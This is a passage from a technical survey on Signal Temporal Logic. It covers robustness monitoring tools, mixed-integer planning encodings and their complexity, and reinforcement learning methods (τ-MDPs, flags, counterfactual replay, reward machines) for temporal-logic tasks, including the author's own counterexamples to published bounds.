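Several current tools implement these algorithms. One is *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a library that generates online and offline monitors for sampled and continuous time and connects to the Robot Operating System and MATLAB. It runs on an ordinary processor and evaluates one signal at a time.

Machine learning programs often have to compute the robustness of many signals at once, along with its gradient, which measures how the robustness would change if each sample changed slightly. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta et al., 2025) computes both on graphics processors. An earlier library, STLCG, went through the signal backwards one step at a time, and each step depended on the result of the previous one. STLCG++ instead writes a copy of the signal for every starting time into a large table, masks the entries outside each window, and takes the maximum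 of every column at once.

This repeats the wasteful scan of every window, but a graphics processor can do thousands of these comparisons in parallel. The drawback is memory use. For a signal of T steps, the table for "always" or "eventually" grows with T², and the one for "until" grows with T³. At 512 steps, T² is about 262,000 and T³ is about 134 million.

Kapoor and colleagues compared the two libraries on six formulas and signals of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor, the new method cut the median computation time by 91 to 98 per cent in the software framework JAX and by 78 to 94 per cent in another framework, PyTorch. It was also faster in most cases on an ordinary processor, but the "until" operator in JAX took about nine times as long as before. In a planning example with a path of about 50 steps, computing the robustness and adjusting the path once took about 92 microseconds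 on a laptop.

They also evaluated one formula for 90,000 different time intervals in a single batch. They report a total time of 1.87 milliseconds but an average of 20.78 microseconds per interval, which would make the total 1.87 seconds. The average matches their claim that the new library is more than a thousand times faster at this task.

### Writing the search as a mixed-integer program

A planner looking for a signal that satisfies a formula has to decide how to satisfy it, such as when to reach the charger or on which side to pass an obstacle. If the system's dynamics are known, a mixed-integer program can represent these decisions. This is an optimization problem in which some variables can take any value in a range and others, the binary variables, must be 0 or 1.

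Suppose a robot on a line starts at position 3, moves at most 1 unit per minute and has to satisfy "eventually[0,3] (s ≥ 5)". The program has a variable s_t for the position at each minute t, with the constraint that neighbouring positions differ by at most 1. It also has a variable ρ for the robustness and a binary variable z_t for each minute, which is 1 if the robot is to meet the predicate at that minute. The formula then becomes

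ρ ≤ s_t − 5 + M(1 − z_t) for t = 0, 1, 2, 3

z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1

ρ ≥ 0

where M is a large number such as 100. If z_t is 1, the last term of the first line vanishes and ρ cannot exceed the margin at that minute. If z_t is 0, the line allows ρ to be as high as s_t + 95 and has no practical effect. Setting z₁ to 1 fails, because the robot can only be at 4 by then. Setting z₂ to 1 works with ρ = 0, and setting only z₃ to 1 gives the best result, ρ = 1.

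For a larger formula, every subformula has its own variable at every time. The variable for an "and" can be 1 only if the variables for all its parts are 1, and the variable for an "or" can be 1 only if at least one of them is. The variable for the whole formula must be 1. "Always" is again treated as a chain of "and", and "eventually" as a chain of "or".

Once all binary variables are fixed, a computer can solve the rest of the problem quickly, provided that the dynamics are linear and each predicate describes a convex region, one without dents or holes. Choosing the binary values is harder, because n variables have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying them all. They let undecided variables take fractional values, which gives an optimistic estimate of the best result a group of combinations can reach, and discard the group if a known solution is already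 better than that estimate. This often removes most of the combinations, but in the worst case it removes hardly any.

### Counting the binary variables

The standard encoding uses one binary variable for each predicate at each time step. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2015) gives the total as p × (H + h + 1), where p is the number of predicates, H the planning horizon and h the horizon of the formula.

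Suppose the charging area and the stairwell in the charging robot's task are both squares. Each of a square's four sides contributes a linear predicate, so p = 8. The formula has a horizon of 60 minutes. If it only has to hold from the start, H is 0 and the encoding needs 8 × 61 = 488 binary variables, which have 2⁴⁸⁸ possible combinations, a number with 147 digits.

*Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) reduces the number of binary variables in two ways. An "and" needs none of its own, because it involves no choice. For an "or" with N numbered alternatives, the binary variables encode the chosen alternative's number in binary. One additional number stands for "none of them", so the "or" needs log₂(N + 1) binary variables, rounded up.

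For "always a and eventually b" over 50 steps, this reduces 100 binary variables to 6. That leaves at most 64 combinations to try, and the number grows only linearly with the horizon.

The new encoding helps the charging task much less, reducing its binary variables from 488 to 413. For each of 46 starting times, the robot must choose among 16 moments to charge, which takes 5 variables per choice and 230 in total. To avoid the stairwell, it must be to the left, to the right, above or below it in each of the 61 minutes, which takes 3 variables per minute and 183 in total. An "eventually" inside an "always" requires a new choice at each starting time, so using fewer variables per choice saves little.

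### How long the solver takes

Kurtz and Lin compared the two encodings on a laptop with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Their simulated robot has limited speed and acceleration and moves on a 15-by-15-metre floor. In the two-target task, it must stay at one of two targets for a few steps, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The narrow-passage task has four obstacles and two possible goals. In the many-target task, the robot must visit at least one target from each of five pairs, and in the door puzzle it must collect keys before going through the matching doors.

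| Task | Steps | Binary variables, standard | Binary variables, new | Seconds, standard | Seconds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | 25 | 1,216 | 89 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Two targets | 50 | 2,616 | 166 | 749 | 13.3 |
| Narrow passage | 25 | 624 | 318 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Narrow passage | 50 | 1,124 | 619 | 169 | 158 |
| Many targets | 25 | 1,144 | 441 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| Many targets | 50 | 2,244 | 846 | over 7,500 | 2,666 |
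| Door puzzle | 25 | 3,432 | 2,355 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Door puzzle | 50 | 11,832 | 8,433 | over 7,500 | 1,392 |

Doubling the horizon of the two-target task roughly doubled the number of binary variables in the standard encoding but increased the solve time more than a thousandfold. The new encoding was faster on all four tasks at 50 steps, although it still took 44 minutes on the many-target task.

The number of binary variables only roughly predicts solve time. The door puzzle, with 2,355 variables, took under 9 seconds, while the many-target task, with 846, took 2,666 seconds. At 25 steps, the standard encoding was faster on three of the four tasks even though it uses more binary variables. Kurtz and Lin suspect that Gurobi uses the extra variables to simplify the problem before it starts searching. When they turned off this simplification for the narrow passage at 25 steps, the standard encoding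 took over an hour and the new one took about a minute.

The solver is guaranteed to find the best plan that satisfies the formula, or to report that none exists. Faster methods, such as following the gradient of the robustness, can miss a plan that exists. Many controllers have to replan at every step as new measurements arrive, and Sadraddini and Belta conclude that the exponential complexity restricts such real-time use to small systems.

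### How hard the problem is in general

Kurtz and Lin state that finding a satisfying signal is NP-hard. For formulas with a finite horizon in discrete time, we can show this by starting with any Boolean formula in variables p₁, p₂ and so on, and replacing each pᵢ with "eventually[i,i] (s ≥ 0)", which means that s is not negative at step i. Some signal satisfies the new formula exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the original. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Finding a satisfying signal is therefore NP-hard even with only one signal, no nested temporal operators and no restrictions on how the signal moves.

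If the predicates and dynamics are linear and the number of time steps counts towards the size of the problem, the finite-horizon problem is also in NP, because a linear program can check a proposed choice of the binary variables in polynomial time.

Continuous time and operators without a time limit make the problem harder. The classic results are for Metric Temporal Logic, whose true-or-false propositions STL can reproduce with one signal each. If formulas may use single-instant intervals, such as "exactly 5 minutes later", satisfiability is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula. Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger showed in the 1990s that it is decidable if every interval has a positive length, although the memory required can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Donzé and colleagues' definition of STL allows only positive-length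 intervals.

### The learner's bill

A reinforcement learning agent usually has no model of its environment to give to a solver. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) give this as a reason to learn from STL formulas instead of optimizing over them in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. They add that planners with short horizons tend to make short-sighted choices, while long horizons require a lot of computation.

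A learning agent still faces the choices that the binary variables stand for. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to visit regions A and B, each at some step from 0 to 160. There are 161 × 161 = 25,921 ways to pick the two times. Once they are fixed, say at 35 for A and 120 for B, the task reduces to reaching one goal after the other, which is much easier to learn. A solver can use its model to rule out thousands of these pairs without trying them, but an agent without a model has to learn from experience which ones work. The agent also needs some memory of what it has already done.

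Suppose that ten of the charging robot's moves during the hour have to be right, and that an untrained agent picks each move at random from the four directions. It succeeds on average once in 4¹⁰ episodes, or about once in a million. At 3 milliseconds per episode, a monitor could check all of these episodes in under an hour, but the robot would need about 120 years to run them at one hour each. A fast simulator shortens that time, and a reward that distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts can reduce the number of episodes.

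## Storing the past so that the reward can be computed

Q-learning needs a reward after every action, and its policy depends only on the current state. Robustness fits neither condition because it is computed over a sequence of states. In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues addressed both problems by adding recent history to the agent's state and replacing the robustness with a sum of rewards.

### Why Q-learning cannot use robustness directly

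The best action can depend on how much time is left. Suppose the formula is "eventually[0,T] (x > 3)" and the agent is at x = 2, having not yet been above 3. At the start of the run, it has time to detour around a risky cell, but one step before the deadline it has to head straight for the region x > 3. A table with one entry per state and action can store only one of these choices.

If the formula has nested operators, the best action also depends on the past. For "eventually[0,T] always[0,5] (x > 3)", an agent that has just arrived at x = 4 must stay above 3, while one that has spent six consecutive samples there can leave.

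The other obstacle is that the objective, robustness, is available only at the end of the run and is a maximum or minimum over time, whereas Q-learning maximizes a sum. For example, a run with margins −1, 2 and −1 has a larger maximum but a smaller sum than a run with margins 1, 1 and 1.

### The last τ states as one state

Aksaray and colleagues consider formulas that consist of one outer "always[0,b]" or "eventually[0,b]" around an inner formula φ. The charging robot's task has this form if we write it as

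always[0,45] (eventually[0,15] (0.5 − c ≥ 0) and always[0,15] (d − 0.5 ≥ 0))

The inner formula concerns only a 15-minute window, so the robot's path over the last 15 minutes is enough to evaluate it. In general, the agent has to store

τ = ⌈h/Δt⌉ + 1

states, where h is the horizon of φ, Δt is the time step and the brackets mean rounding up. The charging robot needs 15/1 + 1 = 16 states, because 15 one-minute steps connect 16 positions. If φ contains no timed operators, h is 0 and the agent stores only its current state.

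Each state of the resulting model, called a τ-MDP, is a list of the last τ states visited in the original MDP. With τ = 3, an agent that has passed through cells 4, 5 and 6 is in the state (4, 5, 6). If it then moves to cell 7, its new state is (5, 6, 7), and this transition has the same probability as moving from 6 to 7 in the original MDP. At the start of a run, blanks fill the missing places.

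A program can compute the robustness of φ from each such list. The robustness of the whole formula is the largest of these values if the outer operator is "eventually" and the smallest if it is "always". This gives the agent a number at every step, but the objective is still a maximum or a minimum.

### Turning a maximum into a sum

To get a sum, Aksaray and colleagues use the log-sum-exp approximation, which replaces the maximum of x₁ to xₙ with

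(1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

where β is a positive constant. The result is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. For the values −1, 1 and 0.5, whose maximum is 1, it gives 1.55 with β = 1 and 1.016 with β = 5. With β = 50, the error is too small to matter. Changing the signs of the values and of the result gives an approximation of the minimum.

They then drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β, which leaves a sum with one term per step. Each term becomes a reward. In this table, r is the robustness of φ on the latest window, and I is 1 if r is at least 0 and 0 otherwise:

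| Objective | Reward for "eventually" | Reward for "always" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | e^(βI) | −e^(−βI) |
| Expected robustness | e^(βr) | −e^(−βr) |

The experiments use β = 50, and e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. When the agent maximizes the probability of satisfying an "eventually" formula, each window that satisfies φ gives a reward of about 5 × 10²¹ and every other window gives 1. For an "always" formula, each window that violates φ gives a reward of −1 and the others give practically 0. The total reward therefore depends almost entirely on how many windows satisfy φ in the first case and how many violate it in the second.

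The sum also lets Aksaray and colleagues use a policy that does not depend on the remaining time, whereas the policy in the earlier method of Jones and colleagues did. This is a further approximation because the best way to maximize a sum over a fixed number of steps can also depend on how many steps are left.

### Two case studies

Aksaray and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. At each step, the agent stays where it is or moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells. A move goes as intended with probability 0.93.

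In the first task, the agent starts near one corner of a 36-cell grid and must reach a region in the opposite corner within seven steps. The formula has no nested operators, so τ is 1 and the agent stores no history. Training took 1,700 episodes and about a minute.

The second task is a patrol on a grid of 16 cells. For 14 steps, every window of three consecutive positions must include both cell A and cell B, which touch at a corner. An agent that alternates between the two cells can take one stray step if it returns immediately. Here τ is 3, which gives 16³ = 4,096 lists of three cells, but only 676 are possible because the agent can only move between neighbours. Training took 2,000 episodes, or about 6 minutes.

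| Task | Objective in training | Satisfaction rate | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region | Satisfaction probability | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| Reach a region | Expected robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Patrol | Satisfaction probability | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| Patrol | Expected robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

On the first task, both policies almost always succeed, but they stop in different places. The margin is 0.5 at the centre of the region's nearest cell and 1.5 at the centre of its deepest cell. An agent trained to maximise the probability of success has no incentive to go beyond the nearest cell.

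In the patrol task, the agent trained to maximize the satisfaction rate achieved a lower rate than the agent trained to maximize robustness. Aksaray and colleagues attribute this to partial credit. When the agent is trained to maximize the probability of satisfaction, a window in which it almost visits both cells earns the same reward as one in which it goes nowhere near them, so it searches at random until it happens to succeed. Robustness gives the near miss a higher score, so the agent can improve step by step.

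An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues shows the same effect more strongly. They trained agents for 1,200 episodes on a similar patrol with windows of four time units. In tests, the policy trained to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula never satisfied it, while the policy trained to maximize robustness always did. They point out that with unlimited training, the probability-trained policy should have been at least as good as the robustness-trained one.

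Partial credit is a plausible explanation, but the training schedule may also have contributed. In the 2016 experiments, the learning rate in episode k was 0.95^k. By episode 200, a new experience moved a table entry only 0.004 per cent of the way towards its new value. The last 1,800 episodes of the patrol training therefore changed little, and an agent that first completed a successful patrol during them could barely learn from it. The convergence theorem that Aksaray and colleagues cite requires the learning rates to have an infinite sum, but these sum to 19.

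Jones and colleagues also offer a proof that, for some "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The proof varies the probability while holding the margins fixed, but a policy can gain larger margins by accepting a lower probability, like the policy described earlier that scored 2 on 70 per cent of its runs and failed the rest. Robustness can therefore be the better training signal even though maximising it is a different goal from maximising the probability of satisfaction.

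### How fast the table grows

If the original MDP has m states, there are m^τ possible lists of τ states. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) measured the practical effect of this in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*. They trained an agent on a laptop for 10,000 episodes of a patrol task on a 36-cell grid, and varied the length of the window in which the agent has to visit both regions.

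| τ | Lists of τ cells (36^τ) | Lists the agent can produce | Entries in the Q-table | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46,656 | 1,936 | 17,000 | 21 minutes |
| 5 | 60 million | 115,600 | 1 million | 290 minutes |
| 6 | 2.2 billion | 902,500 | 8.1 million | failed |

The third column follows from the grid's geometry, and multiplying its entries by the number of actions, nine, gives the table sizes that Venkataraman and colleagues report. Ruling out impossible moves makes the table much smaller, but each additional step of history still multiplies its size by almost 8.

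At τ = 6, MATLAB stopped with an array-size error. A table of 8.1 million numbers needs only about 65 megabytes, so the error probably came from how the program built the table, not from the table's final size. A better-written program might have handled τ = 6, but a few more steps of history would still have filled the laptop's 8 gigabytes.

For the charging robot, with 20 cells and τ = 16, there are 20¹⁶ lists, or about 7 × 10²⁰. From any cell, the robot can reach at most four cells in one step, so at most 20 × 4¹⁵ of these lists, or about 21 billion, can occur. The robot would have to try four actions many times in each of these states. If it recorded its position every second instead of every minute, τ would be 901 and the number of lists would have 1,173 digits.

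Most of this information is unnecessary for the task. The number of minutes since the robot's last charge is enough to determine whether the robot is on time, so later methods replace the list with flags or automata.

A neural network removes the need for the table. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) keeps the list of the last τ states but uses real-valued states and deep reinforcement learning. The list grows only linearly with τ. However, there are still as many possible histories as before, and the network has to generalize from the few that occur in training.

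### Where the performance bound fails

According to a theorem by Aksaray and colleagues, the approximation makes the policy that maximizes the summed rewards at most (log n)/β worse than the best possible policy, where n is the number of windows. They intend the bound to apply to both satisfaction probability and expected robustness. For the patrol, with 13 windows and β = 50, the bound is about 0.05.

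The proof's justification for omitting the logarithm is that the logarithm is strictly increasing, so the policy that maximizes the expected sum must also maximize the expected logarithm of the sum. The bound then follows from the error of the log-sum-exp approximation, which is indeed at most (log n)/β on any single run.

Dropping the logarithm doesn't change how policies rank if each has only one possible outcome, but it can if outcomes are random, because an increasing function preserves the order of individual numbers but not always the order of averages. For example, a coin flip between 1 and 40 has a higher average (20.5) than a guaranteed 10, but the average of its logarithm is lower (about 1.84, compared with about 2.30).

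The following counterexample to the theorem is this report's own calculation. The formula is "eventually[0,10] target", β is 50, and the agent starts outside the target facing two doors. The left door always takes it through the target for exactly one step. The right door leads with probability one half into the target, where the agent stays for all ten remaining steps, and otherwise to a dead end.

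| Door | Satisfaction probability | Expected sum of rewards | Expected log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | e⁵⁰ + 10 | 1.000 |
| Right | 0.5 | 5e⁵⁰ + 6 | 0.547 |

The left door is the better choice, both by satisfaction probability and by expected log-sum-exp. But the agent is trained on the sum of rewards, which is about five times as large for the right door, so it chooses that door and loses 0.5 in satisfaction probability. The theorem's bound on this loss is only (log 11)/50, or about 0.05.

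A larger β does not help, because the right door's expected sum remains about five times as large as the other door's. The experiments' discount factor of 0.9999 makes almost no difference over ten steps. The right door has the larger expected sum whenever its chance of reaching the target is more than about one in ten, so the loss can be close to 0.9.

"Always" has the same problem. Suppose there are ten windows and one policy violates φ in one window of every run. Another policy completes the task in 80 per cent of runs and violates φ in all ten windows of the others. The first averages one violation per run and the second averages two, so the agent learns the first policy, which never completes the task. Littman and colleagues' discounted penalties failed for the same reason.

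With expected robustness, the exponential also distorts how the agent treats risk. With the two margins from the first case study, 0.5 and 1.5, one step at 1.5 earns e⁵⁰ times as much reward as one step at 0.5. For an "eventually" formula, the agent would give up a guaranteed margin of 0.5 for a one-in-a-billion chance of 1.5, even if it would fail the task in every other case. For an "always" formula, it becomes so cautious that it would rather miss by 0.5 on every run than accept a one-in-a-million risk of missing by 1.5.

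The problem did not appear in the case studies because their goals do not conflict in this way. An agent that reaches the region quickly and stays there has a high satisfaction probability and also collects the most rewards. On the patrol task, the agent trained for probability fell more than 0.05 short of the best achievable rate, which is at least the 0.936 that the other agent reached. But the theorem is about fully trained policies, so incomplete training could also explain the gap.

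The paper by Aksaray and colleagues appears to have no published correction, and its record in Boston University's repository lists none. Venkataraman and colleagues, including Aksaray, repeated the bound in 2020, and their proof drops the logarithm for the same reason.

### Objectives that need no approximation

The approximation is unnecessary when the objective is the satisfaction probability. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, add a variable to the state that records whether any window so far has satisfied φ or, for an "always" formula, whether all of them have. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the run if this variable is 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected return then exactly equals the satisfaction probability, regardless of the randomness, and there is no β to choose. In the two-door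 example, the left door has an expected return of 1 and the right door 0.5.

The drawback is that the reward comes only at the end and gives no partial credit. The policy must also depend on the time step, which Kalagarla and colleagues allow for.

Maximizing expected robustness requires more memory, because the best action can depend on the best or worst margin so far, even after the window that produced it has left the list. Suppose an "always" formula has one window left, and the agent can choose either a guaranteed margin of 1 or a coin flip between margins of 2 and 0.4. If the worst margin so far is 2, the coin flip is better, with an expected final robustness of 1.2 instead of 1. If the worst margin so far is 0.5, the guaranteed margin is better, with an expected final robustness of 0.5 instead of 0.45.

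*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a two-step example of this kind to show why the state has to include information about past rewards. If the state includes the worst margin so far, each reward can be the change in that margin. The starting value and the changes add up to the final worst margin, so the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning apply. This makes the state larger, and every possible worst margin needs its own entries in the table.

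In 2015, Jones and colleagues tried to avoid this extra memory. For "eventually" formulas, their update rule uses the larger of the present reward and the future value instead of their sum. If the rewards are 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, this gives the right probability of satisfying the formula, because the value is 1 when the current window satisfies φ and equals the future value otherwise.

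The rule can give the wrong value when margins are real-valued. Suppose one window has scored 0.4, the next will score −1, and the last will score 1 or −1 with equal probability. The rule averages the two possible endings to get 0, then takes the larger of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.4. The final robustness, however, will be 1 in half of all runs and 0.4 in the other half, so its expected value is 0.7. *To the Max* (2024), which studies agents that maximize the largest reward in a run, attributes this kind of error to alternating between maxima and expectations, since changing their order can change the result.

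### Allowing for delays

A policy with a high satisfaction rate can still fail if everything happens slightly late. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the τ-MDP to cover the margin in time. They consider only delays, which they regard as more common in practice than early arrivals.

The designer chooses a number of steps δ, and the agent should complete the task even if its signal is up to δ steps late. To check this, the program evaluates φ on the latest window and on each window that ended up to δ steps earlier, so the agent must store δ additional states. For the charging robot, a tolerance of two minutes increases τ from 16 to 18 and the maximum number of histories from about 21 billion to 344 billion.

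The rewards are exponentials as before. For one objective, I is 1 only if φ holds under every delay up to δ. For the other, r is the lowest robustness across these delays.

Wang and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 episodes on a simulated warehouse robot and tested it on 1,000 runs. In one task, the robot had to reach a storage area on a 36-cell grid and stay there for two steps, with δ = 2. In the other, it had to patrol between two loading stations on a 16-cell grid, with δ = 1.

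| Task | Objective in training | Satisfaction rate | Rate with delay tolerance δ | Mean robustness | Mean time robustness, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage area | Probability | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.994 | 8.8 |
| Storage area | Robustness | 0.957 | 0.950 | 1.274 | 8.2 |
| Patrol | Probability | 0.648 | 0.550 | 0.043 | −3.8 |
| Patrol | Robustness | 0.657 | 0.568 | 0.079 | −3.6 |

In the storage task, the robot took the shortest route and stayed until the end, although two steps would have been enough. We would expect this behavior from a reward that counts windows, and it explains why the tolerance for delay is so much larger than the two steps required.

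The two objectives produced almost the same satisfaction rates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to β = 50, which makes the reward very large when the margin is positive and close to zero otherwise, so the two objectives are nearly equivalent. A smaller β would make them differ more but approximate the maximum less closely.

They claim that their policy for the probability objective converges to the best one as β grows. The two-door example contradicts this claim too, because the argument again relies on the accuracy of log-sum-exp, while the agent is trained on the sum without the logarithm.

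The experiments do not show how much the additional memory helps. Wang and colleagues calculated how much delay each test run could have tolerated, but did not simulate any delays. They also did not train a policy with δ = 0 for comparison, which matters because a robot that hurries to the storage area and stays there would tolerate delays without having been trained to.

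## Replacing the stored past by a small memory

In 2020, Venkataraman and colleagues shrank the τ-MDP by replacing its list of past states with a few counters, which they call flags.

### One counter for each timed condition

Their formulas again have an outer "always" or "eventually" and, inside it, timed subformulas about a window of τ positions. Each subformula has its own flag. For "eventually ψ", where ψ is a condition on the current state, the flag records how recently ψ held. For "always ψ", it records how long ψ has held without a break. If the flag f counts steps from 0 up to n = τ − 1, it changes after each move as follows:

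| Subformula | New flag if ψ holds in the new state | New flag if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| eventually ψ | n | the larger of f − 1 and 0 |
| always ψ | the smaller of f + 1 and n | 0 |

The printed rule swaps the minimum and the maximum. As written, it would erase a visit from memory after one step and count a single good step as a full window.

The old flag and the new state determine whether the latest window satisfies the subformula. The window satisfies an "eventually" subformula if ψ holds now or the old flag was above 0, and an "always" subformula if ψ holds now and the old flag was at n.

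In the patrol task of Aksaray and colleagues, every window of three positions must include cells A and B, so n is 2. Suppose the robot visits A, then B, then a stray cell C:

| Cell | Flag for A | Flag for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

When the robot enters C, both old flags are above 0, so the window A, B, C is fine. If it goes to A next, the window B, C, A is fine too. If it goes anywhere else, the next window lacks A, because A's flag has reached 0.

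With 16 cells and two flags of three values each, the agent has 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 states, compared with 676 histories in the τ-MDP. The actual reduction is larger, because the 676 histories already exclude impossible moves, while the 144 states include combinations that never occur, such as a robot that stands in A with A's flag at 0. At most 46 of the 144 states can occur.

The saving grows with the length of the window. For the patrol on a 36-cell grid that exhausted MATLAB at τ = 6, two flags with τ values each and nine actions give these table sizes:

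| τ | Entries with stored histories | Entries with flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,000 | 2,916 |
| 5 | 1 million | 8,100 |
| 6 | 8.1 million | 11,664 |

For the charging robot, one flag for the charger and one for the stairwell give 20 × 16 × 16 = 5,120 states instead of up to 21 billion histories. Even if the robot recorded its position every second, there would be only about 16 million.

The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of timed subformulas, because each one multiplies the total by τ. If the robot had to visit ten stations every 15 minutes, the flags would produce about 2 × 10¹³ states.

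Flags also don't change the reward. Venkataraman and colleagues keep the sum of exponentials from the τ-MDP, so their agent would choose the wrong door in the two-door example as well. A flag records only whether a condition held, not by what margin, so it cannot be used to compute the robustness of a window.

### Why deeper nesting defeats the counters

To update a flag, the program must check whether ψ holds at the current step. This is easy if ψ is a condition on the current state, but if ψ contains a timed operator of its own, the answer may depend on what the robot does later.

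Sometimes a designer can get around this with a chain of counters, but other formulas need several dates at once. Suppose that a robot carries parcels from A to B, and that its task is

always[0,45] eventually[0,15] (A and eventually[5,10] B)

At each minute up to the 45th, the robot must begin a successful delivery within the next 15 minutes. A delivery succeeds if the robot is at B between 5 and 10 minutes after it was at A.

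Suppose the robot is at A at minutes 0 and 4. If it reaches B at minute 7, the visit at minute 0 becomes a successful delivery, but the one at minute 4 does not, because only three minutes have passed. If it is at B again at minute 10, the visit at minute 4 succeeds too, and the next delivery can start four minutes later than it otherwise could. A counter that stores only the latest visit to A misses the first success, and one that stores only the earliest visit misses the second.

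The memory therefore has to record at which time steps in the last five minutes the robot was at A. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns with one-minute steps, and 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits, with one-second steps. A robot that visits A only occasionally will produce very few of these patterns, so a list of open deadlines can be much shorter than in the worst case.

### Learning from steps the robot did not take

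Flags reduce the number of states, but the agent still has to learn what to do in each one. In the charging task, every cell appears in the table 256 times, once for each combination of the two flags. An agent that has learned to reach the charger with ten minutes left may not have learned to do so with five.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks With Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by calculating additional, hypothetical experience. The robot's movements depend on its cell and action but not on its flags, and the update rule for the flags is known in advance. If the robot moves onto the charger three minutes after its last charge, the program can therefore calculate which flags and reward would have followed if the same move had happened after 12 minutes. In principle, one real step provides an experience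 for each of the 256 flag combinations.

Wang and colleagues generate such counterfactual experiences from the flags and replay them during training. They report that the agent needs substantially fewer real trials to converge. The extra experiences are as accurate as the real step they come from, but they add no information about cells the robot has not visited or actions it has not tried, and they do not change the size of the table.

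*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) had already done this for LTL. Because the automaton for an LTL formula is fully known, a program can replay one recorded run from many of the automaton's states. The method improved learning in finite and continuous environments, with Q-learning and with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of filling in a table.

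### From a formula to an automaton with a clock

In an August 2026 preprint, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt and colleagues propose using a reward machine as the memory for formulas nested to any depth. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a task and issues the reward. They translate the STL formula into this automaton, so the designer does not have to design it by hand.

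The agent observes its environment at separate moments, and the time between them can vary. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore evaluate formulas on the observations without interpolating between them. They also start from a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the MDP in which each step has a duration.

The formula first becomes a one-clock alternating timed automaton. Like the automata for LTL, it has finitely many states, here called locations, and moves between them according to which predicates are true. It also has a clock, and a transition can depend on the clock's value and can reset the clock to zero. "Alternating" means that a transition can branch, either into options of which one must succeed or into copies that must all succeed.

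Their example concerns a target region between positions 3 and 5. The agent has to reach it eventually, and from some point on, whenever it leaves, it has to be back within 1 time unit:

eventually always (outside implies eventually[0,1] inside)

The automaton has five locations:

| Location | Meaning | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| l₀ | The agent has not yet committed to staying near the region | no |
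| l₁ | The agent has committed, and every later absence must be short | yes |
| l₂ | The agent is outside and the clock is running | no |
| l₃ | The agent came back in time | yes |
| l₄ | The agent came back too late or not at all | no |

An "or" in the automaton represents a choice. At l₀, the automaton can stay or move to l₁. Bozkurt and colleagues leave this choice to the agent as an extra action, as in their 2019 method for LTL. If the agent commits to l₁ when it is too far away to reach the region in time, the clock runs out and the agent fails. If it never commits, it never enters an accepting location.

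An "and" creates copies of the automaton that all have to succeed. If the agent is outside the region while the automaton is in l₁, one copy stays in l₁ to detect later absences. Another goes to l₂ with its clock at zero and checks whether the agent returns within 1 time unit. Since every new absence can start another copy, the automaton can have many clocks running at once even though each copy has only one.

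### The memory list

The reward machine stores these copies in a list. Each entry contains a clock value and a probability for each location, and the probabilities across the whole list initially sum to 1. When an "and" creates two copies, each gets half the probability. A copy stays in the same entry unless it resets its clock, in which case it needs a new entry.

The probabilities also soften the predicates. The machine acts as if the predicate's value included random noise, so it no longer treats position 3.1 as definitely inside and 2.9 as outside. In the example, an agent on the boundary counts as inside with probability 0.5. This probability rises linearly to 1 at half a unit inside the region and falls to 0 at half a unit outside.

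After each observation, the reward is r times the total probability in accepting locations, where r is between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting locations and 1 − r² elsewhere, following the 2019 scheme for LTL.

In one step of the example, r is 0.1 and the agent has committed. It was last at 3.1, close enough to the boundary for the machine to open a second entry. The next observation comes 0.9 time units later and puts the agent at 5.0, exactly on the other boundary:

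| Entry | Clock before | Probabilities before | Clock after | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | l₁: 0.8 | 2.6 | l₁: 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | l₂: 0.2 | 0.9 | l₂: 0.1, l₃: 0.1 |
| 3 | | | 0.0 | l₂: 0.2 |

In the first entry, half of the 0.8 counts as inside and stays in l₁. The other 0.4 counts as outside and splits again. Of this, 0.2 returns to l₁, bringing it to 0.6, and 0.2 starts a new clock in the third entry. In the second entry, the clock is still below 1, so half of the 0.2 counts as a return in time and moves to l₃, while the other half stays in l₂. The accepting locations now hold 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the reward is 0.07.

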